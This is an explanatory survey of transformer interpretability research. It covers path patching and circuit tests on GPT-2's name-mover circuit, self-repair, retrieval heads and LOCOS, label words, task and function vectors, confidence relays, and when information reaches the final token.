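Activation patching replaces a state and lets the change affect everything computed after it. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to restrict the effect to a single route. For example, path patching can test whether head 6 in layer 8, an S-inhibition head, affects the queries of the name movers.

1. Run the original prompt and a version with three unrelated names, in which no name is repeated, and store what every head adds in both runs.
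2. Run the original prompt again with the output of the S-inhibition head taken from the changed version. Keep the outputs of all other heads at their original values, but let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record the queries that the name movers would compute in this run.
4. Run the original prompt one last time, insert only the recorded queries, and let everything after them run normally.

If the logit difference falls in the last run, the route from this head to the queries matters. No other head can have passed on the change, because the second step held them all fixed. Each result is an average over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Patching all four S-inhibition heads at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

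Attention knockout can't isolate the S-inhibition head's effect on the name movers, because they all work at "to" and no attention edge connects them. Blocking the edge from "to" to the second "John" in layer 8 would stop the S-inhibition head from reading the name, but it would also affect every other component that uses the head's output. Path patching changes only what one component receives from another.

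The method can detect only information that differs between the two prompts. For example, both prompts have names in the same grammatical places, so a head that only signals "a name comes next" would show no effect.

### Mean ablation and three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues call the 26 heads a circuit, a part of the model responsible for one behaviour. To see how well the circuit works alone, they removed all other heads by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over reference prompts. The average keeps what the prompts have in common and removes what varies among them.

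The researchers averaged outputs over prompts with three different names, because every original prompt repeats a name and an average over those prompts would still carry that information. They also averaged within each template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role. Replacing outputs with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average.

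Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ the same average for the circuit $C$ with all other heads ablated. The first test, faithfulness, measures how close the two values are. They differed by 0.46, which is 13% of $F(M) = 3.56$, so the circuit reproduces 87% of the full model's average logit difference.

A circuit can pass this test and still be only half of the explanation. If a model has two copies of a mechanism, either copy is faithful by itself. Completeness therefore requires that the circuit and the model stay similar after the same set of heads $K$ is missing from both:

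$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The 26 heads evidently leave out something the model can use.

Minimality asks whether every head $v$ in the circuit is needed. A head passes if there is some set $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

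$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold. Some heads barely exceeded it, including one that changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

Faithfulness alone isn't enough to judge a circuit. A simpler circuit with half as many heads was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, with a gap of only 0.1 from the full model, but it failed the completeness test when the researchers removed whole classes of heads.

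The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which stayed active in all these tests. Removing every MLP after the first layer lowered the average logit difference to −1.1, so the heads can't do the task without those MLPs.

Better support comes from testing a prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, a second mention of "Mary" should make it score "John" above "Mary" more often. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and "John" then outscored "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about "John" had no such effect (0.4%), so the longer prompt didn't cause the increase.

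### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and they selected eight of these heads and called them backup name mover heads. Four attend and copy much as the name movers do, while the other four behave in more varied ways. The negative name movers also changed, and one now raised the score of "Mary" relative to "John".

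This tendency of later components to make up for a missing one is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by ablating a head and comparing the change in the head's direct effect with the change in the right word's final score. The direct effect is how much the head itself adds to that score. In the invented example below, head A copies "Mary", head B is a backup, and a late MLP lowers the score of whichever word the heads boost.

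| Added to the score of "Mary" | Normal run | A ablated | A and B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Late MLP | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Everything else | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Head A adds 3.0 points to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 1.0 because other components compensate, an effect called self-repair. Head B makes up 1.5 points and the MLP makes up 0.5. The ablation therefore shows only a third of head A's contribution. Ablating head B as well shows more of what the two heads contribute together.

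The rescaling step before the unembedding divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length, which can hide even more of head A's effect. If ablating head A makes that vector 5% shorter, the score after rescaling is 4.0 / 0.95 ≈ 4.2, and the measured drop in the score shrinks to 0.8 although no other component has changed.

### How common self-repair is

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors models that still work without them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention sublayers at the final token while the model recalled facts. In many cases, a later attention sublayer then contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower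 the top word's score lowered it less. These effects were strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads instead, in several model families and on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

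They traced part of the repair to the rescaling step, which made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They caution that such fractions are hard to measure, so this figure shows only that the effect is sizeable. Another part came from a few MLP neurons that had been cancelling what the head added and stopped when the head's output was removed. These neurons varied with the prompt.

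Backup heads therefore probably don't exist to protect models from damage. Rushing and Nanda note that the rescaling is a side effect of the arithmetic, and that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, even when nothing is ablated. They suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first one does it and leaves less for the rest to do. But they found no sign of self-repair for previous token heads or induction heads.

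Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, describe a related effect that occurs without ablation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add averages about −0.2. Layers further apart don't oppose each other this way. The effect is absent early in training and develops as pretraining continues. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

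GPT-2 is one of the two families without this effect, so the effect can't explain the backup name movers. But it could distort similar measurements in newer models. A component's direct effect would overstate how much of its contribution remains after the next layer, and removing the component might also remove the correction, as with the late MLP in the table.

Because of self-repair, a small loss after an ablation is generally weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits, since a few heads are usually so much more important than the rest that they stand out anyway. They recommend either keeping the rescaling fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the length of the vector most.

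### When the prompt contradicts a known fact

A prompt can supply an answer that conflicts with what the model has stored. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The test used 10,000 facts from CounterFact that GPT-2 small completes correctly without the false statement. When the statement was included, the model favoured the false answer over the true one in 96% of cases.

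This high rate is partly due to the prompt's design. The prompt asks for a redefinition and repeats the false sentence word for word, and induction heads continue repeated text. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would follow a false claim in ordinary text.

In early layers, projections to the vocabulary gave the answer "Apple" its highest score at the token "iPhone" and the answer "Google" its highest score at the token "Google". At the final token, "Google" began to score higher than "Apple" after the fifth layer, and attention contributed more to this lead than the MLPs did.

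All the most active heads attended to "Google", including those that favoured the true answer, "Apple". Those heads helped "Apple" mainly by lowering the score of "Google", much as the negative name movers lower the score of "Mary", rather than by extracting "Apple" from "iPhone". Ortu and colleagues also substantially strengthened the true answer by multiplying a few attention weights after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged.

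The results were similar in Pythia-6.9B. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in both models but found much less specialisation among the heads in Llama 3.1 8B. The way heads specialise in GPT-2 small may therefore be a poor guide to newer models.

### Retrieval heads in long prompts

In the prompts about Mary and John, the answer is only a few words away. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy from much longer prompts. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, hiding a short statement (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and asking the model about it.

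Ma and Okazaki (2026) explain in *From Interpretability to Performance* that a head's retrieval score measures how much of the needle the head copies. At each step, a head counts as copying a token if that token receives the head's highest attention weight and is also the token the model generates. Wu and colleagues call heads that do this "retrieval heads". They found that models derived from the same base model, for example by training on longer texts or for chat, use the same retrieval heads.

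This score would detect a name mover, because a name mover attends to the word the model outputs. The score misses heads that attend to one word and help produce another. Suppose the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower" and the question is "Who lives in Paris?" A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and make the model more likely to output "Yuki".

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, propose a score for this case, which they call LOCOS. As Chughtai and colleagues did in Pythia, they calculate how much each source token $j$ adds, through a given head, to the score of the right answer $y$ at the current token $t$:

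$$\phi_{t,j} = u_y \cdot \big(A(t,j)\, W_O v_j\big)$$

Here $u_y$ is the answer's row in the unembedding matrix and $v_j$ is the value vector of the source token. In the paper's illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to the score of "Yuki", while another gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that score. LOCOS ranks the second head higher, whereas ranking by attention weight would put the first one higher.

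The value-output map's weights are the same for every prompt, so they can't encode where Yuki lives. If a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" and raises the score of "Yuki" rather than some other name, the vector at "Eiffel Tower" must already contain information about Yuki, which earlier attention moved there from the name. In such cases, LOCOS finds the last step of a relayed route.

Gema and colleagues score a head by summing $\phi$ over the needle and subtracting the average sum for an equally long stretch of the other text. In a made-up example with 3,000 tokens, the needle's 12 tokens contribute 4.7 and the other 2,988 contribute 58.3. Twelve of the other tokens contribute 58.3 × 12 / 2,988 = 0.23 on average, so the head's score is about 4.5. The subtraction filters out heads that raise the answer's score no matter which tokens they read from.

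### Testing LOCOS

The researchers tested the scores on NoLiMa, a benchmark where the question shares few or no words with the needle. They ablated a head by replacing its query with an average query, so that the head's attention no longer depends on the question. ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well the model's output matches the right answer. The results for Qwen3-8B, which scores 0.401 with no heads ablated, were as follows.

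| 50 heads ablated, chosen by | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| LOCOS procedure, but with attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Wu and colleagues' score on literal copying | 0.292 |
| Wu and colleagues' score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left performance close to the original. The second row shows that much of the improvement over the older score comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text rather than from measuring what heads add. The attention-only version did about as well as LOCOS in two of the six models tested and better in Gemma-3-27B, where ROUGE-L after ablating 20 heads was 0.118 with heads chosen by attention weights and 0.369 with heads chosen by LOCOS. But LOCOS was more reliable across models. Ablating 50 heads chosen by LOCOS brought performance close to zero in five of the six and to about 0.1 in the other.

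Gema and colleagues also ablated heads that raise the answer's score mainly from tokens outside the needle. Performance stayed near its original level, so the source of a head's contribution matters as well as its size. This control addresses the objection that the test is circular because removing heads that raise the answer's score is bound to lower that score.

Ablating the LOCOS heads barely affected simple arithmetic or recall of stored facts. These models seem to need the heads to find an answer in the prompt, but mostly not to recall one, though self-repair could hide some overlap. The same ablation hurt other tasks with long prompts. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. In the Gemma and OLMo models, ablating Wu and colleagues' heads reduced MuSiQue accuracy more than ablating the LOCOS heads did.

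LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the answer's score. In GPT-2 small, such a measure would find the name movers but could miss the S-inhibition heads, which change where the name movers attend. LOCOS may also favour late layers, where fewer components can alter what a head adds. Gema and colleagues compared their ranking with one from activation patching. Both rankings put the top ten heads in upper layers, but they shared only two of those heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore treat the LOCOS heads as important as a group, but not necessarily individually.

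Ablation can find heads that act through other heads, but self-repair may hide some of them. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used ablation to find heads that copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. They first removed one head at a time in five recent Qwen and Gemma models. After several checks to exclude heads that also respond to other questions, between one and nine heads remained in each model. As a cross-check, they removed heads cumulatively, each time adding the one that caused the largest further loss. This second search can identify a head that the first misses because its backup takes over.

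## Label words and confidence reports: information held at intermediate tokens

When GPT-2 small copies a name such as "Mary", the final token gets the name directly from the position where it appears. In other tasks, the useful information is spread over many tokens, such as a whole film review, or a question and its answer. An intermediate token could collect this information, so that the final token would need to attend only to that token. Researchers have looked for this kind of relay in two text tasks, classification from examples and reports of confidence.

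### Label words in classification

Language models can pick up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. A prompt might contain "Review: A wonderful film. Sentiment: Positive", then an unfavorable review labeled "Negative", and then a third review followed by "Sentiment:". The model should supply the missing label.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed a two-stage account of how a model uses labeled examples in a prompt. (This is a different group from the one that studied name copying.) In their account, early layers move information from each example to the label word that follows it. Later layers move that information from the label words to the final token, here the last colon, where the model uses it to predict the answer. They mainly tested GPT-2 XL, on four datasets covering review sentiment, question types,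 news topics and emotions in dialogue, usually with one example per class.

The idea came from a saliency score, which estimates how much each attention edge matters for the prediction. For the edge by which token $i$ reads token $j$ in layer $\ell$, it is

$$I_\ell(i,j) = \left|\sum_h A_{h,\ell}(i,j)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,\ell}(i,j)}\right|$$

where $A_{h,\ell}(i,j)$ is the attention weight in head $h$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which grows as the model gives the right label less probability. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, so weight times gradient approximates the effect of the whole weight. If a head has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of −1.5, the product is −0.3, and removing the edge should raise the loss by about 0.3. If a second head contributes +0.1, the sum is −0.2 and the score is 0.2. The absolute value removes the sign,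 so a high score can belong to an edge that hurts the prediction.

Wang and colleagues averaged the score over three groups of edges. In early layers, edges from the example text to the label words scored high and edges from the label words to the final token scored low. In later layers, the edges from the label words to the final token dominated. These averages are per edge, so they don't measure how much each group carries in total. A news prompt had about 188 tokens and therefore some 17,600 edges between different tokens in each layer, but only four ran from a label word to the final token. The remaining edges could together carry more than those four, even if a typical one carries almost nothing.

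### Blocking attention into the label words

To test the first stage, Wang and colleagues stopped the label words from attending to any earlier token in five consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Using samples of 1,000 test inputs, they measured how often the output label stayed the same and how much the five most likely words overlapped with the original five.

Isolating the label words in the first five layers changed the output most. Isolating them in the last five layers made almost no difference, even when the researchers included more layers. Isolating randomly chosen non-label words also made almost no difference, which is a useful control because it also cuts off the attention sink.

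For one news article, the five most likely next words in the normal run were "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". With the first five layers blocked, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". "World" was still more likely than the other three labels, so the recorded label didn't change. In this case, the label words had mainly been leading the model to predict a topic as the next word.

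The label words' meanings don't explain the result. In LLaMA-33B, the researchers replaced the two sentiment labels with "A" and "B" and gave the model eight examples of each. It reached 83.0% accuracy, and isolating the labels in early layers again did the most damage.

### Does the final token use the label words?

All of these blocks cut edges into the label words, so they don't test whether the final token gets information from them. Wang and colleagues first examined this second stage with a correlation, using the final token's attention to each label word to predict which label the model would output. In later layers, this gave an AUC-ROC score near 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correlation doesn't show that attention drives the choice, because a final token whose representation already favours "Positive" might attend more to that word as a result.

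Their compression experiment is better evidence. They stored the label words' vectors from every layer and let the model attend to these instead of the full examples. They also had to keep the vectors of formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", because without them the model tended to output common words like "the". The table gives percentages averaged over the four datasets. "Same label" is the share of outputs that match those from the full prompt.

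| What replaces the examples | GPT-2 XL, same label | GPT-2 XL, accuracy | GPT-J, same label | GPT-J, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full examples) | 100 | 51.9 | 100 | 56.8 |
| Formatting and label words as plain text | 51.1 | 38.8 | 53.5 | 40.8 |
| Stored vectors of formatting words and the best of 20 random word sets | 57.5 | 41.7 | 71.1 | 52.3 |
| Stored vectors of formatting and label words | 79.5 | 45.0 | 89.1 | 55.6 |

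The stored vectors do much better than the same words as plain text, so they must contain information from the examples. In GPT-J, using them lowers accuracy by only 1.2 points. But the best random set lowers it by only 4.5 points, so other positions in GPT-J also hold a good deal of usable information.

In another experiment, the researchers multiplied the final token's attention to each label word by a learned factor. This raised GPT-2 XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%, though learning the factors took four extra training examples per class. Putting those examples in the prompt instead lowered accuracy to 46.9%. Changing the final token's attention to the label words can therefore change the model's answer, but the experiment doesn't show how much the unmodified model depends on that attention.

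### Later versions of the account

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) splits the first stage in two. In its account, the token just before the label, such as the colon after "Sentiment", first encodes the example's text, and the label word then merges this encoding with its own meaning. The final token, the colon at the end of the prompt, retrieves the merged vectors that resemble its own encoding of the new text. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) also describes two stages, in which the model first puts the examples in context and then combines them. Its evidence comes from causal interventions that trace the flow of information from individual examples to the prediction on five tasks in Gemma-2 2B.

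*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more exact account for two-class tasks in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. About twenty heads in the middle layers read each example's sentence and write its class into the vector of the label that follows. The class then serves as the label's key, and the label's identity serves as its value. Given a new positive review, the final token would attend to labels that followed positive reviews and take from them the word "Positive", which is all it needs from the earlier examples.

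This fits the correlation between attention and output that Wang and colleagues found, but it places the gathering in the middle layers rather than the first few. The findings also differ for prompts in which no label occurs twice. According to *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the attention sink then takes most of the weight and the heads that read the labels return nothing specific. Wang and colleagues' main tests on GPT-2 XL used one example per class, so no label was repeated, yet they got similar results with two. Either GPT-2 works differently or their measures detect something other than this circuit.

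The newer study also found about two dozen heads that suppress the most recent label. Removing them nearly tripled the margin but left the model biased towards that label. Like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, these heads would look harmful if we measured only their effect on the answer's score.

### Task vectors

In classification, the prompt contains the possible answers. But after "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the model should output "Yellow", which isn't in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested whether the final token, the last arrow, holds the rule that the examples demonstrate.

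The arrow token can also attend to "Corn", so its vector might already contain the answer. To avoid this, the researchers ended the examples with an unrelated word.

1. Run the examples followed by "Plum →" and store the arrow's vector after layer $L$. This is the task vector.
2. Run a new prompt that consists only of "Corn →".
3. Overwrite the arrow's vector after layer $L$ with the task vector and let the later layers run normally.

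The stored vector comes from a prompt that doesn't mention corn, and the second prompt has no examples. If the model outputs "Yellow", the vector must have supplied the rule, and the model must have applied it to "Corn" in the second run.

Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks, including translation, verb forms and capitals, in LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples in the prompt. Without the patch, the models reached only 10% to 20% on prompts without examples. The best layer for the patch was in the middle of the network and was similar across models.

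They also patched task vectors into prompts that demonstrated a different task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense but the vector came from a task that used "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. The final token could still attend to the conflicting examples in all later layers, so in these tasks the model must have finished most of the transfer by the middle of the network.

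Some task vectors yield words that describe the task when projected to the vocabulary. The one for capitals in LLaMA 13B gives "capital" and "cities" along with "Paris" and "Madrid". Hendel and colleagues tested only tasks with one-token answers, and they don't explain how the model builds the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the preceding examples, but calls its formation poorly understood.

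### Function vectors

A task vector is the final token's entire state, which mixes what attention has delivered with everything else in the residual stream. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, isolated the part that comes from particular heads. For each task $t$, they averaged what every head $h$ adds at the final token over many prompts with correct examples, which gives $\bar a_h^t$. They then ran prompts $\tilde p$ in which they had shuffled the answers among the examples, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured the gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

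$$\text{CIE}(h) = f(\tilde p \mid a_h := \bar a_h^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they selected the ten heads with the largest average gain across tasks. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for one task:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^t$$

They added it to the final token's residual stream about a third of the way through the network. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over six tasks, such as antonyms and translation into French. It counts only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples.

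| | No examples | Shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J alone | 5.5 | 39.1 |
| GPT-J with the final token's average state added | 9.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-J with the function vector added | 57.5 | 90.8 |
| Llama 2 70B alone | 8.2 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 70B with the function vector added | 83.8 | 96.5 |

The antonym vector also works in ordinary text. After a phrase like 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the antonym of x in 1.5% of cases without the vector and in 55.2% with it added.

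Because the vector is the same for every query, it can't contain the answer to any particular one. The same was true of Merullo and colleagues' fixed vector for capitals, which they inserted near the end of the network. But function vectors lose most of their effect in late layers, so they seem to depend on later components that use them to compute the answer from the query.

The ten heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, which fits the account of label words as collection points. Todd and colleagues make this connection themselves, but the only evidence for it is the attention weights.

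*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted both kinds of vector at other tokens in prompts with eight examples, and the vectors tended to work only when taken from the colons that precede an answer. A portable form of the rule therefore seems to appear only where the model is about to answer, even if earlier tokens hold the information needed to form it. The researchers could not get function vectors to work without examples in Gemma 3 models, so the method may not work in every newer model.

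### A confidence report and two explanations for it

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) also ask whether information is ready in advance or assembled on demand. They gave Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, a trivia question and the answer it had produced earlier, followed by a newline and an instruction to rate how likely the answer was to be correct. The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model chose a phrase such as "Almost certain".

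Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes its confidence from the question and answer at the final colon, when prompted for it. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model has already stored an estimate at the newline after the answer and retrieves it at the colon. The newline is a good place to test this because the causal mask prevents it from attending to the instruction that follows. However, the prompt opens by introducing an answer that the model gave earlier, which might hint that an evaluation is coming.

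Kumaran and colleagues found that several interventions changed the reported confidence when applied at the newline but had no effect at the next token. They built a steering vector by subtracting the average state in low-confidence runs from the average in high-confidence runs. Adding it at the newline raised the reported confidence most in layers 21 to 25, whereas adding it at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. They also replaced the answer's embeddings with average ones, which lowered confidence to the lowest class, and then restored the newline's clean state at layer 25. This recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's state recovered none. The newline's state at a single layer evidently holds some, but far from all, of the information the report needs.

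The newline's vector carries some information about confidence that still applies when the question and answer are different. The researchers exchanged newline states between runs with different questions to test whether the newline instead holds the answer itself, which the colon could then evaluate. A state from a low-confidence run lowered the confidence in another answer, and a state from a high-confidence run raised it. Exchanges between runs with equal confidence had no such directional effect.

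The newline's vector holds information about confidence beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in reported confidence, and the vector explained another 38%. This added share peaks at layer 40, later than the layers where interventions at the newline have an effect. As in factual recall, information can stay readable at a token after it has stopped affecting the output from there. Probes also found confidence information at tokens where steering had no effect.

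### Blocking the two links

Kumaran and colleagues traced the route by using attention knockout in windows of 12 layers on 500 runs. They replaced the long instruction with a short request for a digit from 0 to 9, to leave few tokens between the newline and the final colon. The table shows how often the model's digit changed.

| Blocked link | Digit changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
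| Newline reads the answer | about 20% | 22 to 28 |
| Final colon reads the newline | about 21% | 30 to 36 |
| Final colon reads the question and answer | about 10% | no effect beyond the control |
| Final colon reads the token after the newline (control) | about 10% | |

The control shows that blocking an apparently irrelevant edge already changes one digit in ten. The newline's link to the colon accounts for roughly another 11 points. Most digits survive each block, so other routes or other layers must be able to supply much of the information. (The digit also changes easily, since a shift from 8 to 7 counts.)

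The order of the two links is consistent with a relay from the answer to the newline, then to the colon. However, the 12-layer windows centred on layers 28 and 30 overlap heavily. The single-layer steering and patching results support the same order and are more precise evidence for it.

### Why the long prompt gave a null result

Blocking the final colon's attention to the newline had no effect with the original instruction, which lists ten confidence classes. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information reaches the colon by other routes. More than a hundred tokens separate the newline from the colon, and any of them could relay the information held at the newline.

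Blocking attention more widely supports this explanation. When the researchers stopped all later tokens from attending to the newline, the first word of the report changed in 20% of runs. Blocking attention to the last token of the answer instead changed it in 50% of runs, but only 20% when the newline could still attend to that token. Blocking attention to the whole answer changed the word in 70% of runs, or 40% when the newline could still attend to the answer. Much of the information the report needs from the answer can therefore pass through the newline, but some takes other routes.

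The explanation also weakens the study's case against just-in-time computation. In the long prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer again had no more effect than the control, and Kumaran and colleagues take this to rule out such computation. But if instruction tokens can relay the estimate from the newline, they could also relay the answer's content, and the colon could evaluate that content without attending to it directly. This is less likely in the short prompt, and the exchange of newline states is stronger evidence against it. The researchers say they haven't identified the route through the instruction or the attention heads involved.

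Results from the other models also suggest parallel routes. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in text before it answers, restoring the newline's state brought back much of the confidence, but replacing it with an average did no harm. Probes found similar information at the end of the reasoning text, which the colon could presumably read instead. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether models that take images and text rely on their reasoning text by hiding it from all later tokens. Hiding all of it made the reported confidence rise again instead of fall, and none of the models relied on the text consistently. The confidence report therefore does not always use the information in a reasoning trace.

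### What establishes a relay

To show that information travels from a source token to an intermediate token and then to the final token, an experiment must show that both links matter and that the first acts in earlier layers than the second. It must also show that blocking the direct link from the source to the final token does less damage, judged against a control edge. The text tasks meet these conditions to different degrees.

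| | Source to intermediate token | Intermediate to final token | Direct link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label words in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | Blocking hurts in the first five layers | Correlation, stored vectors and, in GPT-2 XL, reweighted attention | No blocking test |
| Confidence, short prompt | Blocking hurts at layers 22 to 28 | Blocking hurts at layers 30 to 36 | No worse than the control |
| Confidence, long prompt | Leaving only this link open limits the damage | Blocking hurts only when it covers all later tokens | No worse than the control |

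The short confidence prompt gives the best evidence that the newline relays information from the answer to the colon, but the two links were blocked in separate runs, so the results don't prove that the newline passes on the same information it takes from the answer. If it does, blocking the second link should add little damage once the first is blocked. The long-prompt test that leaves a single edge open comes closest to checking this, because it isolates what the newline can pass on.

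As with factual recall, a knockout can fail to reveal a direct or relayed link because another route makes up for its loss. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), for example, a token reads an earlier answer in two separate ranges of layers, and either range is enough on its own.

Intermediate tokens can also compute parts of an answer, as well as hold a summary of earlier text. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model to find paths in trees with 16 nodes, and it solved 99.7% of new trees. The final token starts at the goal and climbs one step towards the root in each layer after the first, so it can climb at most five steps. For longer paths, other tokens, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, work out separate stretches in parallel in the same layers, and the final token joins them. This relay lets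 the model find paths that the final token doesn't have enough layers to find alone.

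## Capitals, arithmetic and two-hop questions: when the transfer must happen

Attention knockout blocks chosen edges in a band of layers, so it misses information that crosses above or below the band. To find out when the transfer is complete, researchers can instead pick a layer and, from there upwards, either disturb the earlier tokens or stop the final token from attending to them. If the model still answers correctly, the information it needed had already reached the final token, provided that the disturbance removed that information from the earlier tokens. The transfer is complete by the lowest starting layer that leaves the answer correct.

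### Disturbing the earlier tokens

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, asked three 32-layer models (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B) for the capitals of 194 countries. Each prompt included one solved example, and only an exact match counted as correct. They tried four interventions, each starting at some layer $k$.

| Intervention | What the final token can still read above layer $k$ |
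|---|---|
| Freezing | The earlier tokens as they stood at layer $k$ |
| Noise | Meaningless vectors at every earlier token, and its own state |
| Swap | Another country in place of the one in the question |
| Skipping attention | Nothing, including its own state |

Freezing the earlier tokens after layer $k$ is the mildest intervention. The country stays readable in every later layer, so a model that answers correctly may still be reading it. A correct answer does show that the earlier tokens need no further processing. They can't take in new information from one another after layer $k$, so if the country reaches the final token through another earlier token, the first step of that route must be complete by then.

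For the noise test, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz either drew a random vector of the same length as the original or shuffled the original's entries. They did this only at layer $k$ and let the later layers run normally. This destroys the information, but it also feeds random values to the final token and overwrites the attention sink at the first token. A correct answer despite this disruption is strong evidence that the transfer was already complete, but a wrong answer could come from general damage.

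On the capitals task, all three models performed about as well as usual when freezing began halfway up the network, and when noise began in the top 30% of layers. Skipping attention had much the same effect as shuffling. In most of the curves, accuracy was near chance up to a critical layer, then jumped just above it. That layer ranged from 8 (freezing in Llama2-7B) to 25 (shuffling in Yi-6B).

In the swap experiment, the researchers took "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the vectors at "Italy" with those at "France" from the same layer of another prompt. Swaps made below roughly the top third of the network changed the models' output to "Paris", but after swaps within the top third, the output was still "Rome". Agarwal found a similar crossover when patching the subject's own token.

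The swap alone shows only when the models stop depending on the vector at "Italy", because the tokens after it might hold a copy of the information that the final token could read later. But noise destroys such copies too, and the models tolerate it from about the same depth. Together, the two experiments suggest that the final token has the necessary information by about two thirds of the way through the layers. Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL put the attention peak at the final token at the same relative depth.

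### Longer answers

The results were less uniform on two standard tasks. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz gave the models 1,000 questions from SQuAD, in which the model has to find the answer in a paragraph. They also had the models summarise 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and scored each summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. The table shows where each model matched its normal performance.

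| | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Yi-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, freezing | From about layer 20 | Only from layer 30 | From about layer 25 |
| SQuAD, noise | From layers 25 to 27 | Never fully | Never fully |
| Summaries, freezing | In the top 30% | Close, but lower | In the top layers |
| Summaries, noise | Much lower | Much lower | In the top layers |

Some late interventions raised Llama2-7B's SQuAD score above normal. Mistral-7B, however, needed almost all its layers on SQuAD, although freezing from about halfway did little harm on the capitals task.

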